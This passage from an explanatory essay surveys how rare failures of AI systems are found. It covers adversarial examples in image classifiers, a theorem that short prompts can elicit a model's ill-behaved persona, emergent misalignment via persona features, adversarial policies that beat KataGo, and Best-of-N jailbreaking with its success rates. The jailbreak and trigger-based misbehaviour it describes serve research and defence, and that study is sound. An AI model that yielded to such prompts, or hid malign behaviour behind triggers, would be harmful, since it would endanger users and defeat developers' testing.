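The inequality does not limit how far the original, clean picture can be from an error. Suppose a classifier errs only on pictures more than 5.71 from the original. About 1% of noisy versions lie that far out, and a typical noisy version is only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean picture is 5.71 from one. Ford and colleagues observed that clean pictures also tended to have errors nearby in the networks they tested, but no theorem guarantees this.

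They also found an exception. A network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, resisted small changes but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). Earlier researchers had noticed that this network seemed to turn greys into black or white, which removes small changes without making the boundary flatter.

In the five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks the team measured, the distance from noisy pictures to the nearest errors was already close to the greatest the inequality allows. Moving errors farther away would therefore require making fewer errors in noise, which is hard. A CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures with noise of σ = 0.15 got 99.9% of its noisy training pictures right but only 77.5% of new ones.

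### Errors that 20 million tests missed

In an earlier experiment, the same group used data whose distribution they knew exactly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task in 500 dimensions. Each data point lies at random on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

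The team then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so every result was a legitimate data point. The attack found errors an average of 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

An isoperimetric inequality for spheres explains the result. For any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, which is the half-space formula with 1/√n in place of σ. At an error rate of one in ten million, this limit is 0.23. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit.

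A small network with a design well suited to the task had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ after training on a million points. It still had adversarial examples, and by the formula, the average distance to the nearest error was at most about 0.4. When trained on 50 million points, the same design learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. The effect also depends on dimension, since the attack found no errors on versions of the task with fewer than 100 dimensions.

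### Natural photographs and perfect classifiers

These theorems cover added noise and artificial spheres. Natural photographs follow no known formula, and their errors may be farther away at the same error rate. Gilmer and colleagues showed that this is possible for handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

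*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) made a similar estimate for CIFAR-10. It searched for a set that contains 5% of the photographs and grows as little as possible when an attacker may change each brightness value by up to 8/255. The best set it found grew to only 6.3%, compared with 18.1% for the best set found by the method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019).

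In principle, then, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs could be open to attack on only 6.3% of them. The paper leaves open whether any training method can produce such a classifier. Real classifiers do much worse, so the geometry of the photographs cannot be the main reason for their weakness. The result also means that a low error rate on ordinary photographs does not by itself force errors to lie near them. This is consistent with the theorem of Ford and colleagues, which concerns noisy pictures.

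Dohmatob (2020) proves in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that some tasks leave every classifier open to attack, even one that makes no ordinary errors. In the two-spheres task, for example, a point on the inner sphere moved outwards by 0.15 lands on the same spot as the matching point on the outer sphere moved inwards by 0.15. A classifier can give that spot only one label, so an attacker who can move points by 0.15 can make any classifier wrong at least half the time. With photographs, a picture halfway between two classes might puzzle people too, and it is doubtful whether a wrong label for it should count as a mistake.

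The link with random errors also weakens for other kinds of image corruption. Adversarial training made Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network better at handling noise, but its accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast was 55%, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

### Image robustness in 2026

Classifiers have become harder to fool since those experiments, but with a trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust entry for each data set.

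| Data set and largest change to each brightness value | Correct under attack | Correct on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On a CIFAR-10 test that lets an attacker change each picture by a total distance of at most 0.5, the best model on the leaderboard stays correct on 87.3% of pictures. If the boundary were flat, a picture more than 0.5 away from it would have an error rate below one in 3 million under noise of σ = 0.1, compared with 1% in the worked example. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard figures may understate what is now possible.

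Some of the loss in accuracy from making a model robust may be unavoidable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers the simple case of fitting a linear formula to Gaussian data. As the number of dimensions grows, the loss from resisting random changes shrinks to zero, but the loss from resisting attacks does not.

Lange and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, an algorithm can learn a robust classifier almost as accurate as the best robust one. But its running time is the number of dimensions raised to a power of around 100, even if the classifier's error rate may be 10 percentage points above the best. They write that for large modern systems, the goal "remains far from reach".

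A model's resistance to small changes also doesn't show how it handles larger ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers matched an individual person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it about 86% of the time.

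The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with the person. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Text and deliberate misbehaviour

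None of these distances carries over directly to text. A brightness value can change by 0.004, but the smallest change to a prompt is a whole character or word. In the earlier 20-field example, a random form differs from the single dangerous one in 18 fields on average, so a failure can be extremely rare and still be far from typical inputs. Angell and colleagues did find dangerous prompts close in meaning to safe ones, but that finding is about particular models and does not follow from the isoperimetric inequality.

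A network that mistakes a panda for a poodle is also failing in a benign way, because it cannot handle the picture. The inequality holds whatever the cause of the errors, so it would cover malign behaviour too if noise triggered it often enough. But deliberate misbehaviour could be far rarer than any ordinary mistake. For example, a model might misbehave only when a picture contains a long secret code, which noise with σ = 0.1 would produce with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The formula then allows the nearest failure to be 6.8 away, farther than a typical noisy picture.

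## How a prompt can make a rare behaviour likely

A few well-chosen sentences in a prompt can make a behaviour that a language model almost never shows in ordinary conversations its most likely one. Similarly, a tiny change to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. The best prediction depends on what came before. Insults are rare in writing as a whole, but after three insults in an online quarrel, a fourth is quite likely. Developers can use the same effect to turn a model with only pretraining into a crude assistant, by opening its prompt with sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Further training makes helpful replies likely without the samples, but the model's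 replies still depend on the text that precedes them.

### A mixture of two writers

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a stretch of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved parts, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The model acts as if someone tossed a heavily biased coin once to choose which part produces all the text, so the early sentences are evidence about which part will produce the later ones.

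Bayes's rule shows how strong that evidence is. After a prompt s, the odds that the ill-behaved part is writing are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose each sentence of the prompt is e^β times as probable under the ill-behaved part as under the well-behaved one. Each sentence then adds β to the logarithm of the odds of the ill-behaved part, which starts at about log α. (All logarithms in this section are natural.) The table shows the case where α is one in a billion and β is 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148.

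| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of the ill-behaved part | Its weight in the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.7 | 0.0000001% |
| 1 | −15.7 | 0.000015% |
| 2 | −10.7 | 0.0022% |
| 3 | −5.7 | 0.33% |
| 4 | −0.7 | 33% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 98.6% |

A tester who stopped at three sentences would see the ill-behaved part in about one in 300 replies, but two more sentences would make it almost certain to appear. The model would hardly ever write those five sentences on its own, because the coin would first have to land the one-in-a-billion way, but a user can type them in regardless of how the coin lands.

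### The theorem

To make the result exact, Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They measure a model's behaviour after a prompt by the average score of its next sentence. The theorem has three conditions:

- The weight α is above zero.
- The ill-behaved part's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
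- When the ill-behaved part writes the text, each new sentence favours it over the well-behaved part by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. (Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

Theorem 1 states that for any ε above zero, there is then a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. In other words, the whole model behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved part.

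The theorem holds because n sentences written by the ill-behaved part favour that part by more than nβ on average, so at least one sequence of n sentences must favour it by more than nβ. At the length in the theorem, that sequence is at least 4/(αε) times as probable under the ill-behaved part as under the well-behaved one. This ratio outweighs the ill-behaved part's small starting weight and brings the model's average score to within ε of that part's score.

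The team suggests values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, based on experiments on Meta's Llama models. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between 1.1 and 6.7 sentences, depending on the values chosen, so two to seven whole sentences would be enough. The range for log(1/α) corresponds to an α between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. Making the ill-behaved part 160,000 times rarer therefore adds at most 2.4 sentences to the prompt.

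Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. But with β = 5, a developer would have to reduce α below about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰ before the formula gave a length of more than 1,000 sentences. Even that would not guarantee safety, because the formula gives a sufficient length, and shorter prompts may also work.

The common precaution of generating n replies and releasing the best one also adds little. It increases the sum in brackets by log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 replies, so at β = 5 the attacker needs 1.4 more sentences. Opening every conversation with instructions to behave well helps more, because the prompt an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. The model's own polite replies also count as evidence for the well-behaved part, and the attacker has to outweigh those too.

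The theorem establishes only that a suitable prompt exists. With a further assumption about how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence, the team shows that most sufficiently long prompts generated by the ill-behaved part would work. Their estimates imply that 5 to 40 sentences would be enough for a 90% success rate. But an attacker cannot generate prompts from the ill-behaved part of a real model and has to find a substitute.

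### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues also needed a substitute. They fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a small chatbot with safety training, on statements that display a bad trait, such as disagreeableness. The copy then wrote ten prompts of at least ten sentences each. The team fed these to the original chatbot, sampled 32 replies after each sentence, and classified the replies by hand.

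Over the first three sentences, the chatbot's predictions moved steadily towards the copy's. A line fitted to this movement gave a ratio of log(1/α) to β of about three, so the two parts should have equal weight after about three sentences. The replies turned bad at roughly that length, whereas after one sentence they had all been good. They fell into two kinds, some showing the trait and others resisting it, as expected from a mixture. A standard safety instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

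A second measurement in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the theory. It showed that the layout of the prompt mattered as well as its content. The successful prompts were laid out as a chat, with markers between the turns. When the team used a copy that wrote similar statements as plain text, the chatbot stayed well-behaved, and its predictions remained far from the copy's as the prompts grew. The team used this result to estimate β at about 20, with the chatbot standing in for the well-behaved part. But a true mixture's predictions should converge on those of any of its parts once the prompt contains enough of that part's text. The plain-text copy was therefore not a part of the chatbot at any weight the test could detect, even though its statements displayed the same trait.

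The team acknowledges that the copies are approximations. The experiment also covered only mild traits in one small model from 2023, so the three-sentence figure is weak evidence of how long a prompt would need to be for a current system or for more dangerous behaviour.

### Safety training may cut both ways

Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the version of Llama 2 13B that had only pretraining. This model began to give bad replies after a single sentence, and its estimated β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chatbot's, so they conjectured that safety training lowers α but raises β. A model trained thoroughly to be polite gives rude sentences a very low probability, so a rude sentence in the prompt becomes stronger evidence that the text does not come from the well-behaved part.

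Safety training could lower the weight of a model's ill-behaved part and raise β without changing the length of prompt an attacker needs. Suppose the ill-behaved part of a pretrained model has a weight of 1% and β is 1.5. The ill-behaved and well-behaved parts reach equal weight after about three sentences of the attacker's prompt. If safety training cuts the weight to one in a billion but raises β to 7.5, they still reach equal weight after about three sentences, even though ordinary users would meet the bad behaviour ten million times less often.

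The evidence for this is limited to two traits in one family of models. The chatbot's prompts had a chat layout while the pretrained model's were plain text, so the layout may account for some of the difference in β. In practice, the chatbot also resisted the prompts for longer than the pretrained model did. The paper leaves the conjecture open.

### What the theorem assumes

In theory, anyone can split a model's output into a better part and a worse part. The theorem applies only under a much stronger condition, that the worse part stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the better part as the text grows. A nonzero chance of bad behaviour does not guarantee either. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes one harmful sentence in every billion, no prompt can raise its chance of misbehaving. The theorem also does not cover a model that misbehaves only after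 a secret trigger, because its text may look just like a good model's until the trigger appears.

To support their assumption, Wolf and colleagues report that a simple classifier using only a model's internal activations could tell good statements from bad ones about 95% of the time across 100 behaviours. This is evidence that the models represent the difference between good and bad text, but weaker evidence that their output comes from two persistent writers.

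The theorem concerns a model whose weights stay fixed and whose replies go straight to the user. A developer can instead retrain the model when attacks appear, or have a second program block bad prompts and replies. Such a filter is stronger than choosing the best of 1,000 replies, because it can reject all of them. But in tests reported in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), the rate of harmful replies fell as filtering increased and then levelled off above zero. The paper treats the remaining rate as a sign of risk in the systems it tested and does not claim that every possible defence must level off at the same rate.

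The theorem also applies only to the score of the next sentence. One sentence is enough for an insult, but dangerous instructions have to stay harmful and correct over many sentences. According to the paper, the same mathematics would work for whole paragraphs, with different values of α and β.

### How evidence adds up in real models

A constant β implies that the tenth sentence of a prompt counts as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence accumulates in practice. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of some persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and then asked it a new question. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an in-character answer stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off,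 much like the weights in the table above.

A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the model's average behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it. The log-odds grew with the number of examples raised to a power below one, so each additional example raised them by less.

Wolf and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. If the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly enough, the total still grows without limit and a long enough prompt still works, though it may need to be much longer. In the one-in-a-billion example, the two parts reach equal weight after about four sentences if each sentence adds the same amount of evidence. If the total instead grew with the square root of the number of sentences, it would take about 17.

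Two other papers looked for signs of this updating. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gave a model text written in a character's voice. After an ordinary prompt, the model assigned the opening words a low probability, but its predictions improved over the next several dozen tokens. A model that starts with nearly all its weight on the assistant and then updates would show the same pattern, although the paper calls this interpretation speculative. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), as a model read more statements from one persona, its activations moved almost all the way towards a pattern associated with that persona. However, researchers do not know what weights a pretrained model initially gives to different personas, so they cannot check whether it updates exactly as Bayes's rule requires.

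### Personas inside models

Treating a model as a mixture of two parts is a simplification. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a mixture over the many kinds of author whose writing it has learned to predict. Marks and colleagues hold that later training selects and refines one character from this repertoire, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character.

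Some of the best evidence for hidden characters comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank. Bad car advice teaches nothing about bank robbery, which suggests that the model already represents a kind of character who would suggest both, and that the training makes that character more likely.

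The team looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features. The most influential of its 2.1 million features responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became active during jailbreaks that had the model play a character, which suggests that prompts and fine-tuning can activate the same representation.

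The toxic persona feature could also reveal a change that testing missed. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the model still scored 0% on the team's test of misbehaviour, but the feature was more active than before.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model misbehave up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located a set of persona directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not have created them.

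A model can also leave its usual character without an attacker. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely it keeps to the Assistant persona, and calls the model's position along that direction "somewhat fragile". Both deliberate prompts and some natural conversations, including emotional ones, can move the model away from the Assistant.

These findings make it plausible that models contain something like an ill-behaved part, but they do not establish that this part's weight changes as the theorem requires. Strengthening a feature inside the model also differs from writing a prompt. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers the rival explanation that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving its other personas,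 to test whether the Assistant can turn bad without the model losing that ability.

### When harmful text has no effect

In the simplest version of the mixture picture, harmful text in a prompt makes harmful replies more likely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that this depends on how the prompt presents the text. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked about unrelated subjects. Fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned when the advice appeared as documents to consult. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as examples of an assistant's answers.

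This result is consistent with a mixture. A good assistant may well consult a document that contains bad advice, so the document is little evidence about who will write the reply. A record of the assistant giving bad advice is much stronger evidence. β therefore depends on the whole prompt, including its layout, and can't be determined from the harmful sentences alone. The layout of the prompts in the Llama 2 test may have mattered for the same reason.

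Other results from the same study fit less well with the idea that the model simply adds up the evidence. If it did, more examples should strengthen the effect. But in the tests with financial advice, Gemini's effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. The team also found the effect in Grok 4.1 but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. When they strengthened the attack on Gemini by telling it to continue in the same manner, 40% to 56% of replies were misaligned. When a system message marked the text as untrusted evidence, none of 420 replies were misaligned.

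All of this is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some prompt will work, not that eight examples of bad advice will. But it is a reason to doubt that the theorem's formula can predict how a current model will respond to a particular kind of prompt.

Harmless rewording and strings of apparent nonsense can both greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer, though neither contains harmful text typical of a bad character. Researchers found the nonsense strings by having a program search for text that made the model more likely to open its reply with agreement. Marks and colleagues suggest that such a string exploits something like a software bug to produce that opening, and that the model then continues in the way the opening implies. They doubt that the model treats the string as a sign that the Assistant has become more willing to do harm.

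## How deliberate search finds what chance would miss

The program that found those nonsense strings tried one piece of text after another, measured how likely the model was to agree after each, and used the results to choose what to try next. Ordinary users' prompts follow the input distribution, D, whether or not the last prompt came close to causing a failure. A searcher replaces D with a distribution that shifts after every attempt and, if the feedback is useful, ends up concentrated on the failure set.

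Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define such a search generally. In round t, the searcher draws an input from a distribution Pₜ that may depend on earlier attempts, and stops at the first failure. Random testing is the special case in which Pₜ always equals D. It takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the failure rate. A searcher whose distribution produces a failure with probability q per attempt takes 1/q attempts on average, so the search is q/p times as fast. If p were one in a billion and q were 1%, it would be ten million times as fast.

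### How the cost grows with rarity

The table compares random testing with two quantities worked out earlier: the distance to the nearest error for a classifier with a flat boundary, and the prompt length in Wolf and colleagues' theorem with β = 5 and ε = 0.1.

| Rarity | Average number of random tries | Distance to the nearest error, in standard deviations of the noise | Sufficient prompt length, in sentences |
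|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 6.0 | 4.9 |

Random testing takes a million times as much work in the bottom row as in the top row, but the nearest error is only 1.9 times as far away and the prompt is 2.3 times as long.

"Rarity" means something different in each column, however. In the random-tries column, it is the model's failure rate on ordinary inputs. In the distance column, it is the error rate on noisy versions of one picture, and in the prompt-length column, it is the weight of the ill-behaved part of a mixture. So a failure rate of one in a billion on ordinary inputs does not imply that five sentences are enough to make a chatbot misbehave.

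A failing input can also be nearby and still hard to compute. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small photograph, a random step six standard deviations long typically moves the picture only about 0.1 standard deviations towards or away from a given flat boundary, so the searcher has to know the direction. Five 20-word sentences drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations. The number of attempts needed to find the right one depends on how much each attempt reveals, as it did with the warning signs in the 20-field form example.

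### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

When a failure is rare and gives no warning, almost every attempt succeeds and the searcher learns very little. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, found a way round this problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. One kind of agent drove a simulated car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell.

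After a training run of just under 300,000 episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. These falls were too few to learn from, but the agent had fallen far more often early in training. The team used those early records to train a second network to predict how likely an agent was to fall from a given starting position. To find a failure, they drew many ordinary starting positions, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

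The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall by the humanoid, a median speed-up of 3,100 times over random testing. For the driving agents, it took 5 episodes where random testing took about 1,000, a median speed-up of 198 times. Including the time to train the predictor, finding a fall took about 76 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

A tester using random episodes would have needed more than 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the median humanoid agent fall once, so testing the agent would have taken more resources than training it. The team also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random tests, 36 of them never fell, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among them.

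The predictor was less useful for measuring failure rates than for finding failures, because a search can stop at one failure but a good estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. Estimating a rate to within a factor of three with the predictor took 34 times fewer episodes than with random testing for the humanoid, and 14 times fewer for driving.

Every starting position in these searches came from the ordinary distribution, so random testing would eventually have found the same failures. The method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's. If the finished agent had a flaw that its earlier versions lacked, the records would contain no examples of it.

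### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through positions that might follow and evaluates them with a neural network. Go programmers measure the size of this search in "visits", and more visits generally mean stronger play. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

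Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the team started it against early, weak versions. When it began to win, they moved it to stronger versions and then let KataGo use more search. As with the humanoid, the weaker versions provided feedback that the finished system would not have provided.

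Training their first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass its turn when ending the game would make the adversary the winner. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

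So they trained another adversary against the patched program, this time using 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

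The adversary is a poor Go player, and a novice on the team beat it convincingly. (The project's web page *Human games* notes that this test was flawed because the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.) KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was therefore a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

People can carry out the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against one of these, Leela Zero, without training against it.

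KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them.

KataGo rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it loses this way, often until one move before it loses the ring. The failure is benign because KataGo misjudges the position but is still trying to win, as its developers intended. The failure would be malign if KataGo saw that the ring was doomed and lost on purpose. An adversary trained only to win would exploit either kind of flaw.

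### Defences and new adversaries

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win any of 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo's later networks and tried two defences of their own. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training the network to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines results from both papers and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research nonprofit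 FAR AI.

| Network under attack | Adversary | Network's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original, after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023 | New ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
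| KataGo May 2024 | Another new ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Network after nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original, after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped a newly trained adversary at every level of search. Most of the new adversaries used variations on the ring, with differences in details such as its size or the stones inside it. A human player can handle all of these variations about equally well, but the networks did not reliably apply what they learned from one variation to the others.

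The "gift" adversary found a different weakness. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not capture a stone in return, because the rules forbade repeating an earlier position. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The defences made the failures much harder to reach but did not eliminate them. The network that had been through nine rounds lost 81% of its games to a separately trained adversary at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits that adversary won only 4%, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at the same setting.

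Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the network to beat them. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require a way to generate them with much less compute. The attacker had the advantage in these experiments largely because the adversary was trained against the finished network, which had trained only against earlier adversaries.

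The vision transformer lost to ring attacks despite having no convolutional layers, which ruled out one suspected cause. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a purely convolutional network and a mixed one on human games. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. That adversary had never trained against the mixed network, so the test resembles the one KataGo passed in May 2023, shortly before further training of the adversary made the attack work again.

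KataGo's developers released their first official transformer models in July 2026 and described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Given Tseng and colleagues' results, neither the extra strength nor the new design is good evidence that the ring attack has stopped working.

The same contest occurs outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point.

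*GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking language model alongside the models it attacked. As the defenders learned to resist one strategy, the attacker switched to another. Attacks that succeeded against one defender did not always work on others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to its opponent. The defenders also became more robust on tests held out from training. This is encouraging, but in Go the hardest test came from adversaries trained against the finished defence.

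### Ten thousand attempts at the same request

Some searches succeed with almost no feedback. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the appearance of 159 harmful requests while keeping them understandable. They tried up to 10,000 versions of each request on several chatbots, stopping when a chatbot gave a harmful answer. They did not use the replies to earlier versions to choose later ones.

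Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when the team asked each one once, unaltered. The share rose to 41% when the team tried up to 100 altered versions of each request, and to 78% with up to 10,000. It reached 89% for GPT-4o. The team read every answer that an automated judge had flagged, so false alarms do not explain these figures.

Across 500 attempts, randomly altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the original wording, depending on the model. Starting from a better distribution of requests also helped. Another known attack worked on only 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by itself, but when the team combined it with the random changes, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate fell from 6,000 to 274.

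Those chatbots date from 2024. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Claude Fable 5. It used different attacks, so comparing its figures with the earlier ones does not measure progress. Robustness can also fall from one release to the next. The success rate rose to 8.19% against Fable 5.1, and the rate for the attacks that took the least effort, which tried to persuade the model in a single message, rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

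A prompt that works once often fails when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues took the altered text requests that had worked and sent each one 100 more times. The models gave a harmful answer on 15% to 46% of these repeats, depending on the model, and the team gives about 20% as the typical figure. Many of the prompts therefore had a modest elicitation probability, and the search had stopped when one happened to work.

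This matters little to an attacker who wanted one answer and already has it, but it matters more to a developer trying to reproduce the problem. If a prompt's elicitation probability is 20%, a developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

### The dispute over the power law

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict how far an attacker could get with more attempts. If A(N) is the share of requests that have drawn a harmful answer within N attempts, they found that roughly

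−log A(N) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in N multiplies −log A(N) by the same factor. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a factor of about 0.53. On that basis, 1,000 attempts would succeed on 62% of the requests and 100,000 attempts on 88%. When the team fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts on each model, its forecasts for 10,000 were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

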